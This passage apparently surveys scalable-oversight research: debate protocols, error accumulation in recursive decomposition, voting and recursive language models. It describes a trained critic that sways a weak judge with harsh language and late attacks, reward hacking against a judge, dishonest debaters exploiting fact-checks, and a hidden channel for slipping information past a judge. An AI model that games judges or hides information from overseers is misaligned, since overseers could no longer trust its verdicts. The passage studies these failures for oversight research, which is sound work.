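He needs to give probabilities for combinations of ranges. If he treated the first ten ranges as independent, giving each a 90 percent chance of being empty would imply a 35 percent chance that all ten were empty, which contradicts his opening probability of 0. Alice could say that the 0 was too low and collect the difference.

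### What the theorem promises

Alice may be able to guess a flaw's location better than in this example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy she uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell apart from the truth on average. Their proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and adjusts them whenever a test available to Alice would expose a difference from the truth. Each adjustment reduces that difference, and a limited number of adjustments is enough.

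But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so, as they acknowledge, no one could run the procedure. It proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but finding him would take training. His size also grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$ if Alice splits each claim into q parts. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten, so Alice generally has to split each claim into only a few parts.

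The main theorem compares Alice's expected total rewards. If she answers correctly, can answer every sub-question, and has a suitably stable way to split the claim, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ whatever Bob does. If she follows any other strategy, there is a Bob who limits her to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta .$$

The allowance η can be as small as the developers like, but halving it makes Bob about four times as large. The increasing stakes protect an honest Alice. Bob may hide a lie for several rounds, but he must either change his story or have the person at the end judge it, and Alice then gains more than she lost earlier.

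A second theorem covers training that reaches an approximate equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Her answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε if each of the two conditions, answerable sub-questions and stable splits, fails on at most a share $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. This is demanding, since with ρ = 4, three levels (d = 3) and a target of 95 percent, each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

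### Arguments that can survive a mistake

A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors occur in the worst possible combination.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Suppose there are 600 studies, 400 of them favourable. The claim fails only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, then on average 400ε of them are, so 100 or more can be wrong with probability at most 4ε. The split is therefore stable with ρ = 4. An error rate of 1 percent in the studies puts the conclusion at risk by at most 4 percent. (Alice couldn't present all 600 studies to Bob in a single split, though, because of the factor $2^{3q}$.)

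A proof that needs every step is not stable in any useful sense. If it has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, each step has only a 0.1 percent chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 1,000. Without a limit on ρ, Bob could deny a true claim and spread his lie over its parts, understating each probability by too little for Alice to gain from the error.

The original version of the paper defined this stability condition using conditional probabilities (the probability of one part given others), which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error. The new definition uses only the probability of each part on its own.

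Stability also determines how many debates the protocol saves. If claims are split into $q$ parts at each of $d$ levels and Bob picks parts at random, developers have to run about $q^d$ debates to see one flaw. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about $\rho^d$ debates. With ten parts, three levels and a $\rho$ of 4, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000. If a claim needs all ten parts to be true, $\rho$ is 10 and the protocol saves none. It also saves none when a calculation is split in half, because $q$ and $\rho$ are both 2.

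Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument. In this protocol she still expands only one path, but the protocol rejects some correct answers. Alice may know that a theorem is true and be able to answer any question about its proof, but if every proof she can find is fragile, she can't earn the reward. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell such a proof from an obfuscated argument, but this protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice, and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use the protocol for the rest. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

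### Winning honestly with another aim

Even an honest Alice chooses which correct argument to make. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can show this, but she picks evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance, which nobody asked about.

Holland and colleagues treat passing on such extra information as a second objective alongside winning. In the strategy of small shifts described earlier, Alice raises every estimate by Δ if the answer to an unrelated question is "yes" and lowers it by Δ if it is "no". If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is now 150 times the sensitivity K, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself returns "yes". For K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400. Wanting to win therefore gives her almost no reason to avoid these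 shifts, so she has a reason to make them if she cares at all about the second objective. They add that a bonus for accurate estimates might not be enough to prevent this, because Alice may value the second objective more than the bonus.

The amount the judge learns grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the shift and T is the number of rounds, until it levels off. Doubling the shift quadruples this minimum growth rate. With a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million rounds, so the channel is slow for shifts this small. The result also assumes that all probabilities are between 0.01 and 0.99, so no step is nearly certain.

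If Bob can also challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds, an unbiased Alice with a correct claim still wins at least three debates in five, but an Alice who uses a constant shift of 1/(d√W) or more wins at most one in 150. For K = 1, a window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400, but the judge must then check 256 steps instead of one.

Alice could avoid this check by raising her odd-numbered estimates and lowering her even-numbered ones to signal "yes", and doing the opposite to signal "no". Her average error would then be close to zero.

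### Tests on language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B, and stronger models judged the final claims. Bob learned to match the judges' verdicts, while Alice learned from rewards. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the original claim, and Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level even though he had the passage.

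Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, but their experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. Alice's model was updated only every fifth iteration, at most 20 times in the 100-iteration runs, and it hardly changed from its starting point. The judges' verdicts were also noisy. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they didn't plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so they tested whether small models could learn the game at all, not whether the game defeats obfuscated arguments.

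Larger models did learn from a simpler debate in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026). One copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. The solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more than when the proposer argued alone. But in the four-turn version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to use harsh language to call every solution inadequate. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Strong language was enough to sway the judge, so the critic didn't need an obfuscated argument. These results come from one run per condition.

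Other experiments also suggest that debate can help, depending on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a single model on a judge's scores for mathematics. The scores kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell, a problem that debate training could reduce. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat a single AI adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tested debaters by selecting their best attempts instead of training them. Extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit, but improving both debaters worked no better than improving the proposer against a fixed critic.

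Letting the judge check a few facts can make matters worse. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates about three invented worlds. Only the debaters could read the description of each world, but the judge could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement. Each entry in this table covers 318 debates, except the one with 20 checks, which covers 39.

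| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Dishonest wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

In about 60 percent of the cases where checks led the larger judge to change a right verdict to a wrong one, the checking model had wrongly rejected a true statement. When the smaller judge made the same kind of change, the cause was different in about 80 percent of cases. It had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and taken the confirmation as a reason to believe the whole argument. An obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps would contain 999 true statements that such a judge could check.

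## How fast do errors build up as the tree grows?

An argument with 1,000 steps can contain a false step by accident. Suppose everyone in a consultation tree is honest and each call gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The reliability of the final answer then depends on how many of those calls must be right.

If a program adds up the results of 1,000 leaves, the total is right only if every leaf is (leaving aside mistakes that happen to cancel). The chance of that is

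$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. Now suppose the question is which page of a planning inquiry names a certain surveyor. One leaf reads that page, and the callers above it pass the answer up. In a tree of depth 9 and branching factor 2, the path from top to bottom has ten calls. They all succeed with probability $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$, although the whole tree has 1,023 calls.

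The 0.90 figure assumes that mistakes on other branches do no harm. If each of the other 511 leaves has a 1 percent chance of reporting a wrong name for the surveyor, about five will. The callers above need some way to reject these reports, such as asking for the sentence that contains the name. In a debate, nobody visits the other branches, so this problem doesn't arise. If Bob had a 1 percent chance of error at each of his ten choices in the dispute about 1,024 multiplications, he would get all ten right with probability 0.90.

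Many tasks need most of the leaves to be right, but not all. Roy and colleagues trace their program λ-RLM on a text that contains 1,000 questions of various types. The model counts the types in five pieces of the text, and code adds the counts, which come to 200 questions asking for a description and 240 asking for a number. The task is only to say which type is rarer. The model would have to count 20 number questions as descriptions before the two totals were equal, so a few mistakes don't change the answer.

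Without such a margin, large trees need extremely reliable calls. For a 90 percent chance that all billion leaves in cousin_it's tree are right, each leaf can fail only about once in ten billion times.

### λ-RLM's accuracy theorem

Roy and colleagues' third theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of λ-RLM. Let A be the chance that the model is right on a full-size leaf, and A⊕ the chance that a joining step preserves the right answer. For an input of n tokens, with k pieces per split, d levels and a leaf limit of τ,

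$$\text{accuracy}\ge A^{\,nk/\tau}\cdot A_\oplus^{\,d}.$$

The first exponent is proportional to the input length, so the first factor decays exponentially, and doubling the length squares it. But a corollary gives a much milder worst-case bound, under which accuracy falls no faster than some fixed power of n.

The appendix proves the theorem but not the corollary. In the proof, all $k^d$ leaves must be right, which has probability $A^{k^d}$, and the bound follows because $k^d$ is at most nk/τ. The power law comes from a sentence in the main text that rewrites the leaf factor as $(n/\tau)^{\log_k A}$. By the rules of logarithms,

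$$(n/\tau)^{\log_k A}=A^{\log_k(n/\tau)}\approx A^{d}.$$

The exponent should be the number of leaves, but here it has become the number of levels. With a leaf limit of 100,000 tokens, two pieces per split, 99 percent accuracy on each leaf and perfect joins, the difference looks like this:

| Input, in tokens | Levels | Leaves | Chance that every leaf is right | The corollary's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
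| 1 million | 4 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 7 | 128 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 100 million | 10 | 1,024 | 0.00003 | 0.90 |

The corollary is therefore false. On a task that needs every leaf, with independent mistakes and perfect joins, the chance of success is exactly $A^{k^d}$, which falls below any power law as the tree grows. Like the earlier cost estimate, the theorem also counts only one join per level. If the model does the joining and every join must be correct, the exponent on A⊕ for the tree with 1,024 leaves should be 1,023 instead of 10.

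Accuracy does fall more slowly in searches like the one for the surveyor. The path to the answer contains one leaf and d joins, so accuracy is $A\cdot A_\oplus^{\,d}$. If a model joins the results with fixed reliability, this is a power law in n. If code joins them perfectly, accuracy stays at A for inputs of any length, which the theorem lists as a separate case. Both results again assume that the other leaves don't interfere.

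λ-RLM's planner contains the same mistake. Before a run, it checks whether the expected accuracy reaches a target (80 percent in the experiments), and it uses d as the exponent for the leaves too. It would accept the ten-level plan in the last row, even for a task that needs every leaf. If a plan fails the check, the planner tries more pieces per split. That makes the tree shallower, but the text still needs just as many leaves to cover it.

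For tasks that need every leaf, splitting shouldn't help at all under Roy and colleagues' own assumption about long inputs. They assume that a model with a window of K tokens handles n tokens correctly with probability $A_0\rho^{n/K}$, where A₀ is its best accuracy and ρ is a number below 1. If a program cuts the text into L equal pieces, the chance that the model handles all of them correctly is

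$$\left(A_0\,\rho^{\,n/(LK)}\right)^{L}=A_0^{\,L}\,\rho^{\,n/K}.$$

This is never higher than the figure for a single call, and it is lower whenever A₀ is below 1.

In their experiments, however, splitting helped. Qwen3-32B, which has a 128,000-token window, scored 31.2 percent on counting tasks in a single call and 62.5 percent with λ-RLM. Either real models lose accuracy on long inputs faster than the formula allows, or the tasks tolerate some wrong leaves. Roy and colleagues cite a similar comparison as support for the power law, but they average over input lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, which hides how accuracy changes with length.

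### Asking more than once

The standard repair is to ask several copies each question and take the majority answer. With three copies, a leaf fails only if at least two of them do, which has probability

$$3\times 0.01^2\times 0.99+0.01^3\approx 0.0003 .$$

All 1,000 leaves then succeed with probability 0.74. Using five copies per leaf takes five times the work but raises this to 0.99, whereas with one copy per leaf the tree would almost certainly fail. The vote has to happen at each leaf, because if the developers instead ran the whole tree five times and compared the totals, all five would almost certainly be wrong.

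Ought notes that the chance that at least one call fails rises with the number of calls, so a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability. In a 2016 example from Christiano, an overseer relies on ten copies that each fail 1 percent of the time. The combination fails almost 10 percent of the time, and a few more rounds of amplification would bring the failure rate close to 100 percent. He therefore proposed adding a step of reliability amplification, in which three agents talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

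Christiano was mainly worried about agents that turn against the user, but the calculation is the same for honest mistakes. If each of three agents is bad with probability ε, exactly one is bad with probability about 3ε, and two or more are bad with probability about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. If the two good agents can't recognise a bad proposal, a random choice will pick it a third of the time, and the failure rate is again about ε. The failure rate falls below ε only if good agents recognise good proposals more often than chance.

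This is harder than voting on a sum, because a question such as which tram line to build may have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't agree with each other, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1 percent. On a long task, three agents may also start with three different plans. Choosing one agent's first move commits the group to a plan that only that agent understands, and if that agent later fails, the others can't take over. Arguing also takes time that the agents could have spent thinking.

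Whether voting offsets the errors added by amplification depends on the initial failure rate. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, and a vote among three then works as well as possible, reducing a rate of x to about 3x². A rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to 1 in 100 and then falls to about 3 in 10,000, an improvement. A rate of 1 in 100 rises to 1 in 10 and then falls only to about 3 in 100, which is worse than before. The break-even rate is about 1 in 300.

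A reader objected that the proposal assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If the copies usually get a particular question wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. For example, if each copy is right 40 percent of the time and the wrong answers agree, a majority of three is right only 35 percent of the time.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where every step must be right. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

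A separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each move. It received the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call. The program kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

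$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k},$$

where k is the required lead. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a million times and needs 3.06 answers on average. A majority of five always uses five answers but fails about ten times as often, because it can't stop early on easy questions or continue on close ones.

The required lead in votes grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the lead divides the failure rate by about 99, so the task can be about 99 times longer with the same overall chance of failure. If each call handles more than one move, whole sequences of moves must match to count as the same vote, and the computation required rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

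In short responses, gpt-4.1-mini made roughly one mistake per thousand moves. At that rate, a lead of two would give about a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9 percent. The full run had no errors.

Besides voting, the program discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the reasoning in such responses was often confused. Meyerson and colleagues counted how often the first two answers to a step were both wrong. If mistakes were independent, this should have happened once or twice in the entire run. It happened much more often when they accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting, and discarding those responses reduced the number.

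One step still needed 18 votes. Disk 2 was on top of a peg that also held disk 14, and the correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In several responses, the model read the list of disks backwards, treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These responses wrote the new position in two different ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers. The right answer eventually won, but nobody knows why the model made this mistake so often in this position.

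The experiment tested only execution. Every prompt contained a complete strategy: if the last move didn't involve disk 1, move disk 1 clockwise to the next peg; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The researchers had decided what counts as a step. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and they chose it partly because they could check every move. The experiment is therefore good evidence that voting can keep the execution of a correct decomposition accurate over a million steps, but it doesn't show that a model can find such a decomposition.

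In a preliminary experiment on multiplying two numbers, some agents proposed ways to split the problem, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on the parts, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has well-known decompositions, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no usable way to split them, or none that anyone could find in a reasonable time.

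### When the copies agree on a mistake

The calculations for voting assume that copies make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of a model's mistakes comes from a misunderstanding that every copy shares. At 99 percent accuracy per leaf, voting can remove the other nine-tenths of the mistakes, but 0.1 percent of leaves will still be wrong. The chance that all 1,000 leaves are right is then at most 37 percent, however many copies vote on each one. In the earlier example where Hugh firmly believes that 3 × 19 is 67, every copy of Hugh believes it too, so voting can't correct the error.

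Much of a real model's error appears to be shared across its answers to the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave several open-weight models 1,171 problems, eight times each. On the mathematics problems used to tune the methods, taking the most common of the eight answers removed only about a quarter of the mistakes that came from using a single answer.

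Althoubi also measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning, which allows a comparison within the same model. For the smaller version:

| Problems | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, any answer possible | 51% | 38% |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 77% | 65% |

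If wrong answers to the science questions were random, they would match a third of the time. Reasoning increased agreement on wrong answers in all ten comparisons, and in all nine when Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning, so voting became no less useful overall. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a simple majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

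Voting sometimes reduces accuracy. Althoubi cites *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which found that majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of hard science questions for one small model and 66 percent for another. On these questions, the model tends towards a particular wrong answer. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5. The runs had often misread a scene in the same way, such as by counting one person twice across two shots. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that voting over five answers made no meaningful difference on a law school admission test, though the best models missed so few questions that they had little to gain.

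Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option far more often than they would by chance, and that this agreement is stronger among more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

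*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote among 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The paper attributes this to shared mistakes, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Part of the gap must come from giving weaker models the same vote as the best one.

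These tests use questions that are hard for the models as a whole, whereas the moves in the Towers of Hanoi were easy. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong both times. Repetition works well against slips that don't recur, so breaking a task into easy steps makes voting more effective. Repetition doesn't work against a misconception. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, which might help if a particular phrasing causes the mistake, but not if the model has learned something false.

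### Summaries of summaries

Some mistakes happen because the caller is given too little of the problem, and every copy given the same part is likely to repeat them. OpenAI ran into this problem in an early large test of recursive decomposition. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, which had a context window of 2,048 tokens, to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of summaries, and usually reached a single summary of the book three levels above the leaves.

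People read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, as did some human summaries, but on average the model's were much worse. They often read like lists of events. They also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single step of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating at each level.

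That comparison probably exaggerates how much quality fell with height. Raters judged each intermediate summary only against the text the model had received, which above the leaves was other summaries. A faithful summary of a wrong summary could therefore score well, and only readers of the whole book would notice the mistake. Another test avoids this problem by having a second model answer questions about the stories from the summaries. Its answers overlapped more with the reference answers when it used summaries from one level below the top (21.0 on a standard measure) than when it used the final summary (18.5). Some of that loss is unavoidable because the final summary is shorter.

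One of the errors came from *Pride and Prejudice*. The model was given only a short passage in which a character is asked for her hand, and it reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that she was being asked to dance. Three copies of the model given the same passage might well have all made the same error. Other information was lost without any error. A growing resentment, for example, may show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so it never reaches the top-level call.

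Training the higher levels was also difficult. The input summaries got worse towards the top of the tree, and raters agreed with each other less when the summaries were incoherent, so the training signal got worse too. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on only the first group of leaves and the summary directly above them.

Wu and colleagues wanted the model to be able to check the original text when a summary was unclear, but its context window was too small. Later systems can do this. GPT-5 can read two hundred pieces of 600 tokens, or 120,000 tokens, in one call, and an RLM can go back to any passage of a longer text. But the tree was also meant to let people check the work without reading the book. Reading a book took them more than 12 hours, and a longer context window for the model doesn't reduce that time.

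## What happens when language models call themselves to greater depth?

When GPT-3 summarised novels, a program decided how many levels of summaries to produce. With a recursive language model (RLM), developers set only a maximum depth, and the model decides how much of it to use. Beyond depth 1, the sub-calls are RLMs too, so each can handle a piece that is too large to read at once, but can also make every mistake the top-level model can make.

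### Four tests at four depths

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues gave RLMs maximum depths from 0 to 3 on four sets of questions:

- **CodeQA** has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files, which run from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- **BrowseComp+** is the test with 1,000 documents described earlier. Each of its 150 questions needs facts from several documents.
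- **OOLONG** gives the model a list of short questions, 131,000 tokens in total. The model has to work out the type of each one and then answer a question about the totals, so almost every entry matters. There are 50 tasks.
- **OOLONG-Pairs** uses a shorter list of 32,000 tokens but asks for all the pairs that meet some condition, so almost every pair of entries matters. There are 20 tasks. The score, called F1, falls both for wrong pairs in the answer and for right pairs missing from it.

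| | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, single call | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
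| Depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's average score over the four tests rises from 56.5 at depth 0 to 66.8, 70.0 and 71.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. More than half of the improvement comes with the first level of calls, and nearly all of the rest comes from one test, OOLONG-Pairs. The average cost of a run on that test fell from $0.69 at depth 0, where the model could not make sub-calls, to $0.39 at depth 3.

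Some runs cost far more than the average, though. On OOLONG at depth 2, the mean cost was $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25. Zhang and colleagues found that the median RLM run was cheaper than the median single call, but the mean was higher because a few runs had trouble finding an answer and kept going.

In the GPT-5 rows, GPT-5 worked only at the top level, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. The rows for depths 2 and 3 therefore show what happens when GPT-5-mini may write code and delegate, which makes the gain on OOLONG-Pairs more impressive. But runs need not reach the maximum depth, so a run in the bottom row may have used only one level.

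The test sets are small, so minor differences in score are unreliable. Every CodeQA score is a multiple of 2, which is consistent with a set of 50 questions. If so, GPT-5's fall from 66 to 58 is a difference of four questions. On OOLONG-Pairs, a single task can move the average by as much as 5 points. The clearest effect of extra depth in the table is on BrowseComp+, where Qwen3-Coder answered 67 of 150 questions correctly at depth 1 and 102 at depth 2.

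### Do syntax errors explain the difference?

Zhang and colleagues say that Qwen3-Coder does worse on average at greater depth because it often writes code with syntax errors, which the programming environment can't run. At greater depth, sub-calls write code too, and they fail in the same way. In the depth-1 runs, Qwen3-Coder made many more of these errors than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer.

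However, the average fell only slightly, from 43.2 at depth 0 to 41.5 at depth 3. Without BrowseComp+, it fell from 42.4 at depth 1 to 33.0 at depth 2, so a large loss on the other three tests and a large gain on BrowseComp+ nearly cancel out.

The explanation fits OOLONG best. Qwen3-Coder's score there rose when it could call ordinary models and fell by 22 points when the sub-calls could write code. The explanation doesn't fit the first drop on CodeQA, from 66 to 56 between depths 0 and 1, because sub-calls at depth 1 write no code. It also doesn't account for the gain on BrowseComp+, where the sub-calls presumably made the same kinds of errors.

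The difference may come from how many sub-calls have to succeed. A BrowseComp+ answer depends on a few documents out of 1,000, so a sub-call that crashes on an irrelevant batch doesn't affect the answer. A sub-call that can search its own batch with code may also find a passage that a single reading would miss. On OOLONG, every failed sub-call leaves the count incomplete. Zhang and colleagues counted errors only at depth 1, so their data can't show whether errors spread this way through deeper trees.

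When the parts of a reasoning problem depend on each other, how the model splits the work matters more than whether it can split it. On LongCoT-mini, a set of such problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent in a single call and 50.6 percent as an RLM of depth 1. But the RLM did much worse than the single call in mathematics (5.6 percent against 26.0) and computer science (11.0 against 40.4). When the prompt included hints on how to decompose the problems, the RLM, still at depth 1, beat the single call in all five subjects and solved 65.6 percent overall.

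### Almost a hundred times slower

Daren Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested depth 2 with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. (He is not the Wang who modelled chains of authority among agents.) Besides OOLONG, he used S-NIAH, a simple retrieval task where the model must find one phrase or number in a long, unrelated text.

| | S-NIAH, DeepSeek | S-NIAH, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
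|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on a retrieval question in a single call, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi's slowest condition averaged 545.5 seconds. Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink" and describes three ways runs failed.

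In the first, the model answered from memory and ignored the text. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a passage, DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", apparently a blank that the test software failed to fill in. A model that sees the whole passage can still find the only number in it, but a sub-call that gets the question without the passage can only guess.

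In the second, Kimi was supposed to reply with the word "Answer" and a number. Instead, it returned code that belonged in its workspace, a line of Python that would have printed them. This run used depth 1, so deeper recursion wasn't the cause.

The third was endless checking. DeepSeek spent more than twelve minutes on one OOLONG question at depth 2, labelling entries, tallying them and requesting the same results again. It produced only 11,715 tokens and returned its working instead of the short answer required. On the retrieval task, DeepSeek's token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, while the time nearly quadrupled. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early and others got stuck in loops. Token limits alone would have been poor protection against such long runs.

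The slowdown is much too large to be due to chance, but the changes in accuracy are harder to judge. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions. On the retrieval task, DeepSeek got 20 right with a single call, 17 at depth 1 and 14 at depth 2. If depth made no difference, a gap as large as the one between a single call and depth 2 would appear about once in 50 tries, and one as large as that between depths 1 and 2 almost half the time. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that an RLM is a bad tool for simple retrieval, but weak evidence that depth 2 is worse than depth 1.

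DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG is misleading. Wang explains in the appendix that the model had found the answers but wrapped them in long explanations, which the scoring program rejected. In the main text, Wang still treats the rise from 0 to 42.1 as proof that one level of recursion enables complex reasoning. The rise may only show that the RLM's instructions led to shorter answers. Kimi's results had a similar problem at first. The RLM software couldn't parse the tags around the model's reasoning, so every recursive run failed until Wang removed the tags.

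His OOLONG inputs were also no longer than 65,536 tokens, half the length that Zhang and colleagues used. Kimi scored 86.6 by reading them in a single call, so recursion could add little.

### Letting a program do the splitting

If recursion works badly because models write bad control code, results should improve when models don't have to write it, and weak models should benefit most. Roy and colleagues report this pattern for λ-RLM, in which ordinary code does the splitting and joining. They compared it with ordinary RLMs on nine open-weight models with 7 to 405 billion parameters. λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons: all 12 with weak models, 11 of 12 with medium ones and 6 of 12 with strong ones. It was also three to six times faster.

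These are the averages of their results over the nine models:

| Task | Ordinary RLM | λ-RLM | Models that did better as ordinary RLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 26.6 | 36.8 | Llama 405B |
| OOLONG | 40.0 | 54.4 | Llama 405B, Codestral |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | none |
| CodeQA | 37.0 | 42.6 | Llama 405B, Llama 70B, Qwen3-235B, Codestral |

λ-RLM gains most on OOLONG-Pairs because code forms the pairs once the model has sorted the entries. It lost most often on CodeQA, where Roy and colleagues say that strong models did things the fixed program can't, such as reading files several times, going back after a wrong turn and dividing code by function. Six of its seven losses were to models in the strong group. Codestral, a model specialised in programming, is in that group although it has only 22 billion parameters, which suggests that skill at writing code matters more here than size.

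In a separate test with the small Qwen3-8B on OOLONG, Roy and colleagues let the model write its own control code again and left the rest of the system unchanged. Its score fell from 48.3 to 24.1, and its time per question rose from 62 to 242 seconds. Choosing the number of pieces at random lowered the score to 31.5, so a fixed program also needs a sensible way to choose that number.

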